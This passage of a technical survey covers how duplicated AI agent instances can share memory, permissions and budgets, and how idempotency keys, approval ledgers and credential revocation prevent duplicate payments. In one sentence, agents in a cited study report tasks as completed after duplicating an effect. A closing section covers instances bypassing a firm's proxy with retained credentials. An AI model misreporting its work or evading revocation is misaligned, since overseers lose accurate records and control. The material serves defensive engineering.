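All this depends on a rule for combining the work. Under the crudest rule, *last-writer-wins*, each write replaces the one before. Khan reports that when four agents wrote to one key under this rule, updates silently disappeared in all 20 trials. The paper gives this result in one sentence and refers to a section about a different test, so the result is hard to assess. It isn't surprising, however, because each write replaces the whole text, as when A overwrote B's notes in the memory file.

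### How conflict-free data types merge

A *conflict-free replicated data type* (CRDT) is a data structure whose merge rule brings all copies to the same state once they have received the same updates. The order and grouping of the updates must not matter, and merging an update a second time must change nothing. The copies therefore end up the same even if the network delivers messages late, out of order or more than once.

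A simple CRDT could count the invoices that the accounts assistant has processed. Each instance stores one count for A and one for B, and increases only its own. To merge two copies, it keeps the larger value for each count.

| Copy | Processed by A | Processed by B | Total |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Both, before the network fails | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| A's, after A processes two more | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| B's, after B processes one more | 3 | 3 | 6 |
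| Both, after merging | 5 | 3 | 8 |

Last-writer-wins would leave a total of 6 or 7. Adding the two totals would count the first five invoices twice and give 13. Taking the larger number works because A's higher count always includes everything in its lower one.

A set that only grows is simpler still, since merging two copies means keeping every entry in either. Deleting entries is harder, because merging with a copy that missed the deletion would bring the entry back, so designers usually record a deletion as another entry.

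Prose is harder, because no merge can preserve both A's note of 60-day payment terms and B's note of 30 days as the answer.

### How StateFuse keeps both claims

The memory system in *StateFuse* (Volkov, Li and Luo, 2026) does not choose between such claims when it merges two copies. It stores permanent entries for evidence, claims, retractions and decisions, and the merged copy keeps all of them. Both payment terms survive, and the system deals with the contradiction when it reads the entries.

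1. It leaves out any claim that a retraction has withdrawn.
2. It groups the remaining claims by subject and property, such as this supplier's payment terms.
3. If a property can have only one value but the group contains several, it creates a *conflict set* that lists them.
4. When an instance asks for the terms, a program called a resolver either picks a claim or declines to choose and returns the conflict set. It can't alter the stored entries.

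A retraction can target a single entry by its identifier or a claim by its meaning, such as "this supplier accepts payment after 60 days". Retraction by meaning also suppresses copies of the claim that arrive later from an instance that was offline. In one test, it handled all 13 correction tasks, while retraction by identifier handled 10 because the exact identifier wasn't always available. But the published rule has no time limit, so if the supplier returned to 60 days next year, the old retraction would apparently suppress the new claim too.

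Volkov and colleagues compared several stores on 50 synthetic tasks, with the same allowance for checking facts before acting. An agent whose store kept only the latest value succeeded in 60% of the tasks and made a confident mistake in the other 40%. With a cautious resolver, StateFuse reached 100%, as did simpler stores, including one that just listed the competing values and one that kept a raw log. With a less cautious resolver, StateFuse reached 80%. Keeping the competing values and being willing to hold off therefore mattered more than StateFuse's design, and Volkov and colleagues conclude much the same.

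Caution can also prevent far more correct answers than wrong ones. On 282 questions from MemoryAgentBench, a public test of agent memory, every store was right 97.5% of the time when it simply chose an answer, partly because the latest fact was often correct. Cautious resolvers reduced this to 64.9%, while wrong answers fell only from 2.5% to 2.1%. An accounts assistant set up this way might keep asking the firm about conflicts that the supplier's latest email would have settled.

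### How MELD merges knowledge

StateFuse needs claims in a regular form, but two instances may word the same fact differently. *MELD* (Lovén, Sauvola and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol in which each agent keeps its own memory and decides what to do with every claim it receives from another. The software looks for an exact match, scores the similarity of the wording, and uses a small language model to detect contradictions, then assigns the claim one of five outcomes.

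| Outcome | When it applies | Example |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Insert | No stored claim is similar enough to compare | The first note about a new supplier |
| Merge | Both claims state the same fact in the same setting | "Accepts payment after 60 days" and "has 60-day terms" |
| Relate | The claims are related but distinct | The same terms at a supplier's French and German branches |
| Conflict | The claims contradict each other | 60 days and 30 days |
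| Reject | The incoming claim is out of date or no longer active | A note that the firm has already overruled |

A merge keeps both wordings and marks one as deprecated, so the firm can correct a mistake later. The worst mistake is to merge two different facts. In a test on 104 pairs of claims, MELD merged one of the 78 pairs it should have kept apart. It caught 96% of the contradictions, but about a quarter of the conflicts it reported weren't real. The researchers wrote the pairs themselves and tuned the software on similar facts, so it may do worse on a firm's own notes.

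Merging separate memories didn't make facts harder to find. Lovén and colleagues divided the material for 200 questions among three memories and then merged them. A search of the merged memory for the five best entries found 63.0% of the relevant facts, compared with 61.9% in a single central store.

The links that MELD creates between claims can depend on the order in which the claims arrive. Only each claim's status has a CRDT's guarantee that copies will converge regardless of order. From lowest to highest, the statuses are active, deprecated, overruled and revoked. Every memory keeps a growing set of status changes and applies the highest status in it.

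To test this, the researchers ran 30 trials on three machines. In each trial they withheld messages between one machine and the other two, so each side applied only its own change to a claim's status. They then delivered both changes to all three machines in random order. The machines agreed again in all 30 trials under MELD's rule, but in only 11 under last-writer-wins.

The 30 successes show that the program follows its rule, since the highest value in a set can't depend on the order of arrival. The comparison also uses a weak form of last-writer-wins, in which the last change to arrive wins. If three machines each receive two changes in random order, all three will finish with the same one in a quarter of trials. A store that compared timestamps would also have brought the machines back into agreement, but possibly on the wrong status.

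### A permission granted on one side and revoked on the other

Suppose permission P-9 lets the assistant pay a certain supplier without asking, and the link between instances A and B fails at 10:00. At 10:05 an employee working with A grants P-9. At 10:10 the firm's owner, working with B, revokes it. A pays the supplier at 10:20, and the link returns at 10:30.

| Rule | Status of P-9 after the link returns |
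| :- | :- |
| The last change to arrive wins | Revoked at A, granted at B |
| The latest timestamp wins | Revoked at both, or granted at both if A's clock is more than five minutes fast |
| The highest status wins, as in MELD | Revoked at both |

Under the first rule, the instances swap positions, because each receives the other's change last. MELD's rule is the safest of the three for payments, because mistakenly restoring a permission can lose money, while mistakenly leaving it revoked delays an invoice.

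However, nothing can lower a status once it has risen, so if the owner later changes their mind, the firm has to issue a new permission. This creates another gap, because if the employee had issued a new permission, P-10, for the same payments, revoking P-9 would have left P-10 active. The owner would need to revoke permission for those payments in general, much as StateFuse retracts a claim by its meaning, and the firm would then need a way to grant it again later.

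MELD also relies on its members being honest. They all authenticate messages with one shared key, and Lovén and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious member could claim authority it doesn't have.

No merge rule undoes the payment at 10:20, because A acted on the permission it had. The firm could make A confirm its permission each time it pays, but then A couldn't pay anyone while cut off, and one reason for sharing authority was to keep working through a network failure.

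### Dividing a budget beforehand

A shared budget raises the same problem even if nobody changes a permission. Suppose the firm sets a budget of 100 and the link between A and B fails before either has spent anything. Each sees 100 available and spends 80. When the link returns, the counter described above merges correctly and shows a total of 160, but the firm is already 60 over budget. A CRDT makes the copies agree on what happened, but it can't stop the instances from jointly breaking a limit that neither could check alone.

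The firm can prevent this by dividing the budget in advance, which database engineers call the *escrow method*. If A and B each receive a share of 50, each may spend only while its own total stays within its own share. In symbols, let s be an instance's share and x what it has spent:

if s_A + s_B = 100, x_A ≤ s_A and x_B ≤ s_B, then x_A + x_B ≤ 100.

Each instance can check its own condition without contacting the other. In the example, each would refuse to spend 80. This keeps the firm within budget but also blocks a purchase that the whole budget would have covered.

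A *bounded counter* is a CRDT that records each instance's share, its spending and any transfers between shares. If the link is working, A can request 30 from B. B must lower its share from 50 to 20 before A raises its own to 80. If B's message confirming the transfer is lost, the 30 stays unused until B resends the message. If A raised its share first, the two could briefly spend 130 between them.

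The division gives each instance sole authority over its share, so each share has the problems of a single owner on a smaller scale. Suppose A is still running, but the controller marks it as dead and starts another copy from a checkpoint. Each copy of A then has a share of 50, and with B they could spend 150. If A really has died, nobody can safely reuse the rest of its share without knowing what it spent. Dividing a budget therefore suits instances that the firm started deliberately, each with its own identity, much better than accidental duplicates. The firm could limit the damage by giving A and B separate payment cards with limits of 50, because two copies of A would then draw on the same card.

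### One writer for each item

Most of the assistant's work is harder to divide than money, because each invoice needs one instance to handle it and each note needs one instance to keep it consistent. The firm can instead divide the work by item. For example, A could maintain the suppliers' terms and B the payment schedule. Both can read everything, but each may change only the items it maintains.

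S-Bus is meant for this arrangement. Its server stores each item with a version number and records which versions each agent has fetched. Suppose B reads version 3 of the terms, which allows 60 days, and starts work on the schedule. A then saves version 4, which allows 30. When B tries to save its schedule, the server rejects the save because the terms have changed since B read them. B has to read the terms again and revise the schedule. Unlike in the Continuity Kernel, changes to items that B never read don't affect whether it can save.

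Khan tested this with four agents that each designed one part of a data system and read the other three parts. None of 638 saves relied on an outdated version with the check on, compared with 590 of 639 with it off. The second rate was high because the test had all four agents constantly changing parts that depended on one another. It isn't clear that the check improved the work. In 600 separate trials where each agent had its own item, a language model judged every result coherent, with or without the check.

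The check made results worse when four agents all wrote to the same item. The server made agents retry until most of their changes had gone in, and the judge found contradictions in all 90 results. Under last-writer-wins, which discarded three of every four changes, it found them in 85.6%. Khan never compared the judge's coherence ratings with people's, so the exact figures are uncertain. A plausible explanation is that the agents' changes conflict. If four agents propose different allocations for one investment portfolio, keeping all four makes the document worse. Khan recommends that agents take turns in such cases.

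*Token Coherence* (Parakhin, 2026) adapts a method from computer processors, where several cores keep copies of the same memory. Its agents keep local copies of shared documents, and a central authority service controls which agents may change them.

1. An agent asks the service for the sole right to write to a document.
2. The service marks the other agents' copies as invalid and grants the right.
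3. The agent edits its copy and sends back the new version.
4. The service stores that version, and the other agents fetch it when they next need it.

The main aim is to avoid sending every document to every agent after each step. In simulations with four agents and three documents, a variant that invalidates copies only after the new version is ready used 95.0% fewer tokens than full resending when documents rarely changed, and 84.2% fewer when agents wrote in half of their actions. The simulations counted tokens without running any language models.

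The right to write is a lease that lasts 30 seconds by default. If the new version hasn't arrived by then, the service restores the previous one and discards the work in progress. Parakhin observed this on slow cloud machines, where replies took more than 20 seconds and valid changes were lost because the model hadn't finished writing. The lease-length problem therefore arises separately for each document.

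An automated check of the protocol with three agents covered about 2,400 states and never found two writers at once. When Parakhin removed the invalidation in step 2, the check soon found a state with two writers. But the model has no expiring leases, so the check doesn't cover a writer that resumes after losing its right to write. The protocol also assumes that the authority service never crashes.

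### Plans that outlast the facts behind them

Even if every note has one writer and all the copies agree, an instance may still be following a plan based on an earlier note. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* is about plans that stay outdated after someone corrects the memory they were based on.

Suppose A reads that a supplier allows 60 days for payment, and plans to pay an invoice dated 1 October on 30 November. Ten minutes later it receives B's note that the terms are now 30 days, and the firm confirms this. A's memory is now correct, but A still plans to pay on 30 November. Because the plan doesn't include the payment terms, a search for contradictions may well miss it, and A would then pay 30 days late.

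Agents often work from what they read earlier. Khan found that, across 8,400 recorded steps, 73.9% of agents' references to shared items were to items they hadn't fetched at that step. S-Bus can still reject a save if the agent fetched the item earlier in the session and the item has since changed.

However, fetching the item again isn't enough if the model keeps text that it based on the old version. In a test designed to expose this weakness, an add-on detected references to shared items and fetched the current versions. The server's records were then up to date, but the add-on didn't make the model rewrite its text. All 20 trials failed, as they did without any protection.

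Outdated information doesn't always make the result worse. In about 1,000 other runs, Khan had four agents edit one item. When one of them worked from an old copy, a language model judged 29.1% of the results corrupted, compared with 40.6% when all four had current text. Khan attributes the difference to agents with the same current text proposing redundant changes, while the outdated agent worked on something else. That may help with open-ended writing, but it doesn't justify using outdated information for tasks such as paying an invoice, where the date has to be right.

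The assistant could reduce the risk by storing each plan with the versions of the notes that the plan relied on. If one of those notes changed, the software would block the plan's next step until the model had reworked that step. For the October invoice, the plan would list the supplier's terms, so after B corrected them, the software would hold the payment until A had calculated the new date, 31 October.

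## Whether a recovered agent can safely repeat a tool call

Each of the five views is a way to decide who may act next, but none gives the new instance a record of what the old one has already done. Suppose instance A sends the payment for invoice 114 and crashes before the bank replies. Instance B takes over as the rightful owner and finds a note that a payment was under way. A fence that blocks former owners won't stop B from paying again, because B is the current owner.

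From B's side, three different histories look the same.

| What happened to A's request | What B should do |
| :- | :- |
| It never reached the bank | Send it again |
| The bank paid, but its reply went missing | Nothing |
| It is still travelling and will arrive later | Nothing |

A recovered agent can ask the bank whether a payment went through before paying again, but this check can miss a request that is still in transit. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine recent models on six simulated services, including billing and email. Li made selected requests go wrong in various ways and compared the models' behaviour with a ledger of what the services had done. When a service had done the work and only its reply was missing, the strongest models, told to do everything exactly once, created a duplicate in 0.5% of episodes, because they checked first. Weaker models created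 duplicates in 18%. When the request was still in transit, the check found nothing, and the same strong models created a duplicate in 56% of episodes.

Li also proves that better checking can't rule out duplicate payments if the bank doesn't recognise repeated requests. Suppose B follows a rule that always replaces a lost payment within T seconds of the timeout. A's request may have been lost, or it may be delayed and reach the bank after δ seconds. The bank's records take a further λ seconds to show a new payment, so until δ + λ seconds have passed, every query returns the same answer in both cases. If δ > T + λ, B sends its own payment before it can tell which case it is in, and if A's request was only delayed, the supplier is paid twice.

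The proof no longer holds if someone guarantees a maximum delay. If the bank discarded every request older than 120 seconds and its records lagged by 30 seconds, B could wait 150 seconds, check once, and safely pay if no earlier payment appeared. According to Li, few services publish such a limit. In tests where delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour per episode prevented fewer duplicates than the remedy described next.

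B could also leave the invoice alone and ask a person, but only if it recognises a reason to ask. Li's agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated an effect.

### How an idempotency key removes the guess

An idempotency key is an identifier sent with a request so that the receiver carries out the request only once, even if the sender repeats it.

1. The assistant's software creates a key, say "pay-114", and saves it together with the exact request.
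2. A sends the request and the key to the bank, and no reply arrives.
3. B reads the saved request and sends it again with the same key.
4. If the bank has already handled that key, it returns the original result. Otherwise it records the key and makes the payment in one indivisible step.
5. If A's request turns up later, the bank treats it as a repeat.

B can resend the request without knowing which of the three histories is true, because resending is right in all of them. Li proves that resending with the same key until a reply arrives produces exactly one effect, provided the service carries out the request for each key at most once and answers repeats with the original outcome. If the request covers a batch of changes, the service must also continue an interrupted batch from where it stopped.

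When Li let every request that changes something carry a key, the share of episodes with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. Agents used the keys in 98% of episodes without any other change. In every remaining case of duplication, the agent had either sent its first attempt without a key or changed the key when it retried. Without keys, software that silently resent failed requests on the agents' behalf reduced the share of episodes in which every effect occurred exactly once from 72% to 50%.

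A service must also decide what to do when a request reuses a key with different details. Li's billing service follows the rules of Stripe, a payments company, and refuses such a request. If B misread the invoice and asked for €510 instead of €500 under "pay-114", the bank would refuse the request instead of making a second payment, alerting the firm to the discrepancy. This protection lasts only while the bank stores the key, so a firm that resumes a payment after a long weekend needs to know how long the bank keeps it.

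Idempotency keys are already standard advice. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTREL03-BP03 Implement comprehensive state management and checkpoint-based recovery* tells developers that recovery from a checkpoint is safe only if every step can run several times with the same result, so external calls need these keys. The guidance assumes that the repeated step starts from the same input, but a language model restored to an earlier checkpoint may write a new request.

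### Why a restored model may write a different request

Because a language model samples its output, it may word the request differently or generate a different key after a restore. Making the model always choose its most likely output doesn't fully prevent this. *ACRFence* cites evidence that rounding in graphics processors can still change the text.

The paper's main experiment used Claude Code with Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, and a simulated bank that recognised duplicate transfers by their reference numbers, which the model made up. When the researchers restored the agent to a checkpoint from just before a completed transfer, it made the transfer again under a new number, and the bank accepted it. The duplicate transfer went through in all 10 runs with a restore and in none of the 10 without one.

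Ten runs on one task can't establish a precise rate, since a true rate of 75% would still give ten out of ten about 6% of the time. But the direction of the result is hardly in doubt, because a new random number almost never matches the old one. The experiment is most informative about who should choose the reference number. If the software had set it before saving the checkpoint, both requests could have carried the same number.

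*Safe to Resume?* provides broader evidence that restored agents change course. Its researchers ran 347 tasks on each of five systems, restored a randomly chosen checkpoint from each run, and repeated what followed three times. In 67.7% of the 1,735 executions, the repeats differed in a way that could affect the task's outcome. One system, E2B, restores the files and memory of the whole working environment, yet 175 of its 347 executions diverged. A more complete checkpoint therefore doesn't make a model repeat itself. The researchers found that agents diverged when the restored state didn't specify the next step or the conditions for success, so a checkpoint that specifies them should help.

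Most of these differences were not duplicate payments. Only 2.3% of executions left an external effect that the restored agent had no record of, mainly because few of the tasks had lasting effects on outside services. The 67.7% indicates how often a retry may differ from the original, not how often the difference does damage.

Software can compute a key from the action instead of relying on a saved one. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes software that does this by hashing the agent's identifier, the type of action, its content and the period in which it occurs. If B writes the same payment as A in the same period, it gets the same key. The software also checks whether the action has taken effect, and retries only if it confirms that the action has not.

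Hashing helps with exact repeats, but the hash changes if any character changes. "Invoice 114" and "Inv. 114" would produce different keys, and a restore that runs in the next period would also produce a new key. Removing the period from the hash would make the bank treat next month's identical rent payment as a repeat. A key based on the invoice number avoids both problems because the firm owes each invoice once, however the model words the payment. Such a number is harder to find for an email reminding a supplier to send a document.

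For services that don't accept keys, Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues rely on the check alone and describe the remaining window for duplicates as small. Li's results suggest this window is small only when requests rarely arrive late.

The proposed remedy, ACRFence, would use a proxy to record every irreversible tool call outside the agent. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new call with the record. If the new call had the same intent as a recorded one, the proxy would return the old response without executing the call again. If they differed, it would block the new call until somebody explicitly started a new branch of the agent's work. The researchers haven't implemented this design, and they acknowledge that the comparing model could misjudge a call or be deceived. If it mistook the payment of a second, genuine debt for a repeat of the first payment, the supplier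 would go unpaid for the second debt while the agent's records showed a successful payment.

The paper's survey of 12 agent frameworks found reports of unwanted or repeated tool effects in every one, including emails that CrewAI sent twice and repeated card charges in n8n, a tool for automating office work. None of the 12 guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once. The survey relies largely on users' reports, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs in each framework.

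### Approvals that reappear

A restore can also bring back permission that the agent has already used. Suppose the firm's owner approves one large payment with a single-use token. The assistant makes the payment, and somebody then restores it to a checkpoint from just before the payment. The assistant has the token again and no memory of using it. A service that checks only whether the token is genuine will accept it a second time, perhaps for a different payment.

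*ACRFence* tested whether an agent restored from a checkpoint could reuse an approval. Both attempts succeeded when the service checked only the token's signature. When the service kept its own record of used tokens, it rejected every attempt, because restoring the agent's checkpoint did not erase that record. Restoring the server's database can undo this protection. The paper cites a report that a single-use token reappeared after someone restored a snapshot of Vault, a product that stores credentials.

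Even a perfect record of used tokens doesn't prevent a duplicate action if the agent can request another token. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who confirms one transfer of $500. The authorisation service issues a token and the transfer succeeds, but the reply is lost, so the agent requests authorisation again. The first token is recorded as spent, so the service issues a second one, and another $500 leaves the account even though the user approved only one transfer.

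### Counting uses of the approval

Xu and colleagues' system, CapLease, counts uses of the approval instead. It identifies an approval by three things:

α = (σ, e, b)

Here σ is the action, including the user, the operation, its full details and its target; e is the event in which the user confirmed it; and b is the number of uses the user allowed. A durable ledger allows only one record for each combination of action and confirmation, so a repeated request returns the existing record. Each permitted use then passes through three states.

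| State | Meaning |
| :- | :- |
| Issued | The approval exists and nobody has started to use it |
| Prepared | An instance has claimed this use, and the ledger has fixed its idempotency key |
| Committed | The receiving service has returned a receipt with the same key |

The $500 transfer then survives a lost reply.

1. The user confirms the transfer once, and the ledger creates a record with b = 1 in the Issued state.
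2. A claims the use. In one indivisible step, the ledger moves it to Prepared and fixes the key.
3. A sends the transfer with that key. The bank pays, but the reply goes missing and A crashes.
4. B starts from a checkpoint in which the transfer hasn't happened, and requests authorisation for it.
5. The ledger returns the existing record. After the authorisation service has registered B as the new executor, B continues the Prepared use with the same key.
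6. The bank recognises the key and returns the original receipt, and the ledger moves the use to Committed. Only one $500 transfer has taken place.

The fourth step works only if B's checkpoint was saved after the user confirmed the transfer, or if B can recover that confirmation from elsewhere. If B asks the user again and the system treats the answer as a new confirmation, the ledger will create a second approval. Xu and colleagues therefore require a repeated request for the same confirmation to return the original event. They treat any failure to do this as a fault in one of CapLease's trusted components.

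The ledger must also recognise a repeated action when the model writes the call differently. CapLease converts each request to a standard form using tool-specific rules. In a test on 324 pairs of calls with the same effect, these rules cut the share treated as different actions from 13.9% to 0.9%. They didn't match any of another 324 pairs whose effects differed.

Xu and colleagues tested how often agents repeat a high-risk action when its outcome is uncertain. They ran models from three families on 282 actions, with four kinds of uncertain outcome and three runs of each, which produced 10,152 trajectories (records of an agent's steps). The agent proposed an equivalent action again in 39.8% of them.

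| Uncertain outcome | Share of trajectories with an equivalent repeat |
| :- | :- |
| Lost acknowledgement | 58.0% |
| Timeout | 46.0% |
| Ambiguous result | 31.0% |
| Delegation or restart | 24.0% |

A service that tracked only tokens rejected every spent token but issued a new one for each of the 4,036 repeats, while CapLease issued none. The 58.0% is not directly comparable with Li's 0.5% for lost replies because it counts proposals to repeat an action, whereas Li counted duplicate effects. Li's agents also had explicit instructions to act exactly once, and most of the services let them look up what had happened.

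The researchers then killed and restarted the system under 12,000 schedules, covering twelve possible failure points. No used approval became available again, no approval exceeded its limit, and no effect occurred twice, as long as the receiving service honoured the key. In a separate test, eight processes tried to use the same approval at once, and CapLease never admitted more than the limit. This test also covers the case where A and B are both running and both try to make the transfer.

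Xu and colleagues also built an ordinary server ledger with the same records and the same three states. CapLease gives the agent a signed description of the approval, while the server ledger gives it only a reference and keeps the details on the server. The two protected equally well in every replay test. The protection comes from a durable record that several instances can't change inconsistently, so it doesn't matter whether the agent holds a signed description or a reference. The accounts firm could get the same protection from a well-designed database table. It would have to keep that table out of the agent's checkpoints, because both designs assume that nobody ever restores the ledger to an earlier state.

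A correct refusal may still leave an agent unable to finish its task. On 100 tasks under attack, agents completed 9 safely after a plain refusal, 37 when the refusal came with structured feedback, and 55 when they used the stated reason to make a new plan. The ledger's refusal to B should therefore include the reason, which is that the transfer is already in progress.

### Recording the request before sending it

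Engineers who build *durable execution* systems could object that much of this machinery is unnecessary. Their systems log each step's result outside the running process. After a crash, a new process reads the log and reuses the recorded results instead of running those steps again. If the log already contains the model's decision to pay invoice 114, B can use that decision without asking the model again.

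1. The model produces the payment request.
2. The software saves the exact request and its key in the log, and waits until the log confirms the save.
3. It sends the request to the bank.
4. It records the bank's reply.
5. After a crash, B reads the log. If there is a reply, B uses it. If there is a request without a reply, B sends the saved request again, unchanged, without consulting the model.

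Durable execution handles the problem of changing requests well, because the model makes each decision only once and its randomness can't change that decision later. It also avoids the choice between saving a checkpoint before an external action and saving one after, because it records only that a request is about to go out, which is true whether or not the bank later pays. *Safe to Resume?* tested both orders by interrupting 96 small workflows between the action and the checkpoint. When the agent acted first, recovery went wrong in 90 cases, typically because the agent repeated the action. When it recorded completion first, recovery went wrong in 93, because the agent skipped an action that had never happened. The interruption always came at the worst moment, so these figures don't predict how often such failures occur in use.

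There is some direct evidence that this works. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested DBOS, a durable-execution engine, by killing a process that was waiting for a human decision. A new process continued from the log without repeating the effect of the step that had already finished. But the engine had recorded that step's result before the process died, so the test didn't cover a crash after the bank pays but before its reply is recorded. In that case, B must resend the request and depends on the bank to recognise the key.

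An earlier checkpoint can defeat the method even if the log worked perfectly.

| What B starts from | What happens to the payment request |
| :- | :- |
| The end of the log | B finds the saved request and sends it again unchanged |
| A checkpoint from before the decision, with the later log entries deleted | The model decides again and may use a new key |
| A checkpoint from before the decision, with the log intact | The model may write a new request, which the software has to match with the old one |

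The third case is difficult because people often restore an agent to get a different decision. If the firm's owner restores the morning's checkpoint after finding a credit note for €20, the assistant should work out a new payment of €480. Replaying the old request for €500 would ignore the credit note. But if the bank has already paid €500, paying €480 as well would be worse. The agent should replay the request after a crash, but after a deliberate change of plan it must first take the old payment into account.

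Khan proves that software can't always tell whether a repeated approval is a duplicate or a request to act again. Suppose a workflow has already acted on an approval, and the same "yes" arrives again for the same checkpoint. If the message is a duplicate, the workflow should do nothing more. If the owner wants a second branch of the work, the workflow should perform the approved action once more on that branch. When nothing in the message distinguishes the two cases, the software receives identical input and must get one of them wrong. If it chose at random, it would still be wrong at least half the time in one of the cases. The solution is to mark a new branch explicitly. The firm could then reuse the old key when it recovers from a crash and issue a new one when it wants a second effect.

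LangGraph, the framework used in many of the systems that lost state on restart, lacks such a distinction. When Khan answered an approval request with "yes", then returned to the same checkpoint and answered "no", LangGraph used "yes" both times. The fault also appeared in all 80 runs with two Claude models. The rule that causes it is useful because it makes a repeated "yes" harmless, but it also discards a genuine change of mind.

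### What current frameworks do after a crash

Khan tested five frameworks, at the versions current in July 2026, mostly with small, fully predictable programs. Khan counted the effects in a separate record rather than relying on each framework's own records.

| Framework | What its documentation promises | What Khan observed |
| :- | :- | :- |
| LangGraph | Successful steps don't run again on resume | True after a pause for approval, but a completed task ran again after a crash |
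| CrewAI, with checkpoints | Completed work doesn't run again | A completed step ran again |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Code before a wait may run again, so developers must make it safe to repeat | It ran again, as documented |
| pydantic-graph | Interrupted runs can resume | It refused to resume after a crash in the middle of a step |
| AutoGen AgentChat | Developers store the saved state themselves | Loading the same state twice caused no extra effects |

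So a developer who moves the accounts assistant from one framework to another may change how many times it makes a payment without changing the payment code. The CrewAI result is especially troublesome because the framework rebuilt its state from the beginning, and the final state looked correct. If the repeated step had charged a card, the agent's records would have shown one charge while the bank's records showed two.

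The tests also included two processes that resumed the same pending approval at once, which is close to A and B waking together. With LangGraph and a shared database, both processes carried out the approved action in all 10 attempts, and again in all 10 when the processes ran on separate machines. In a larger series on one machine, with 2 to 16 processes, 400 approvals should have produced 400 effects but produced 2,628.

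The danger lasted as long as the approved step ran, because LangGraph didn't finish recording the approval as used until the step ended. If an agent waits a minute for its model during that step, the approval stays open for that minute. Khan's fix makes each process claim the approval in the shared database before starting the step, much as CapLease moves a use from Issued to Prepared. When the test was repeated with this fix, one process continued and the database refused the other all ten times.

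Khan makes no claim about how often these failures occur in deployed systems. Two earlier LangGraph faults were gone by the version Khan tested, so developers should repeat such tests with each release instead of relying on the July results. Changing the database alone would not fix the problems found in the crash tests, because LangGraph behaved the same way with all three storage options Khan tried.

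### Which guarantees need the receiving service

The firm can enforce some limits entirely with its own software. For an approval with limit b, Xu and colleagues write the guarantees as a chain:

effects ≤ uses admitted ≤ uses issued ≤ b

The first inequality depends on the bank, because one admitted use may involve several attempts to send the same request. The ledger enforces the second and third regardless of what the bank does.

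| Guarantee | What it requires |
| :- | :- |
| Nobody starts more uses of an approval than the user allowed | The firm's ledger |
| B sends exactly the request that A sent | The firm's log |
| A spent approval stays spent | A durable record at the service that accepts the approval |
| The supplier receives exactly one payment | A bank that honours the key, or one that limits delays, never processes a request twice and lets B check the result |

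Forbidding retries doesn't guarantee that the firm will make at most one payment, because some networks deliver a single message twice. Without keys, this produced duplicates in 74% of the relevant episodes with Li's strongest models. Li also tested a hypothetical helper that could see every request still in transit. It achieved exactly one of each effect in only 87% of episodes, because it couldn't stop a service from acting on both copies of a message that had no key. When software attached a key to every request, the figure was 99%.

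If a service doesn't accept keys, the right policy depends on whether repeating the call or leaving it undone would do more harm. If B can't determine whether a reminder email went out, it can send another, since a duplicate would at worst annoy the supplier. If it can't determine whether a bank that doesn't accept keys has paid €50,000, it should leave the invoice marked as unresolved until someone at the firm has confirmed with the bank what happened to the first request.

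## Whether an instance with its own credentials can be shut out

An idempotency key prevents a second payment only if the instance sends the key. Similarly, leases, epoch checks and versioned records bind only the instances whose requests pass through the controller or a tool that does the checking. For example, if B has replaced A but A still has the bank's own token, A can bypass the firm's payment proxy.

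The token is probably a *bearer* token, which works for whoever holds it, so the bank can't tell A from B or from a thief. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of standards and technologies for identifying agents, points out that anyone can copy a container image or an API key indefinitely, and that the copies are cryptographically indistinguishable. It cites research by the software company Gravitee in which 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% gave agents their own identities.

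A better credential wouldn't necessarily help. According to Otsuka and colleagues, a credential can show which model is running and that a trusted operator issued the credential, but not that only one instance is using it. They warn that one agent could distort a vote among agents by running as hundreds of instances that all present the same credential. Even two instances sharing a credential could each pay the same invoice.

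The firm can often shut out an instance without telling copies apart. If B has its own credential, the firm can revoke A's, which shuts out A and every copy of A. This is harder when two running instances share a credential and the firm wants to keep one of them. Suppose the hosting company restores a snapshot of B's machine, creating an exact copy, C. Revoking the shared credential stops both B and C, so the firm has to start a new instance with a new credential. This works only if C can't use something in the snapshot to obtain the new credential too.

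Developers have four main remedies: short-lived tokens, tokens bound to a key, attestation of the running instance, and a separate service that holds the secret.

### Short-lived tokens

1. An instance identifies itself to an issuer and receives a signed token with an expiry time.
2. A service that receives the token checks the signature and the expiry time without contacting the issuer.
3. The instance asks the issuer for a new token before the old one expires.
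4. To shut the instance out, the firm tells the issuer to refuse the next renewal.

The current token keeps working after the fourth step because the service can't detect the revocation. If the firm revokes a 60-minute token just after it is issued, the instance can still act for almost an hour.

| Token lifetime | Longest delay after revocation | Average delay, if revocation comes at a random moment | Renewals per hour |
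| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 1 |
| 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 4 |
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 12 |
| 1 minute | 1 minute | 30 seconds | 60 |

Renewing credentials twelve times an hour is trivial for one assistant, but a company with 10,000 agents would go from 10,000 renewals an hour to 120,000. Shorter credential lifetimes also mean that agents stop sooner when the issuer goes down.

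The copy C starts with whatever token was in the snapshot. If the snapshot is a month old, that token has expired, but the snapshot may also contain the secret B uses to renew its tokens. With that secret, C can keep obtaining tokens for as long as the issuer accepts it. The issuer could replace the secret at every renewal and accept each one only once. If B and C both presented the same secret, the issuer would detect that two copies existed, but it couldn't tell which was the original. If C renewed first, B's request would look like the intruder's.

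A service can also detect a revocation before the token expires. It can check every request with the issuer, which takes time and makes the service depend on the issuer. Or it can subscribe to notices under the Continuous Access Evaluation Protocol, a standard from the OpenID Foundation, an industry body for login standards. Otsuka and colleagues explain that the issuer notifies subscribed services as soon as it withdraws access. But a service may accept a revoked token if it misses the notice or is restored from a backup made before the notice arrived. A short token lifetime limits the damage in both cases.

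### Tokens bound to a key

*Demonstration of Proof-of-Possession*, or DPoP, is a published internet standard that makes a stolen token much less useful by requiring anyone who uses it to also have a private key.

1. The instance generates a private key and a matching public key.
2. The issuer ties the token to the public key.
3. For each request, the instance uses the private key to sign a short proof that covers details of that request.
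4. The service checks the token, the signature, and whether the key is the one tied to the token.

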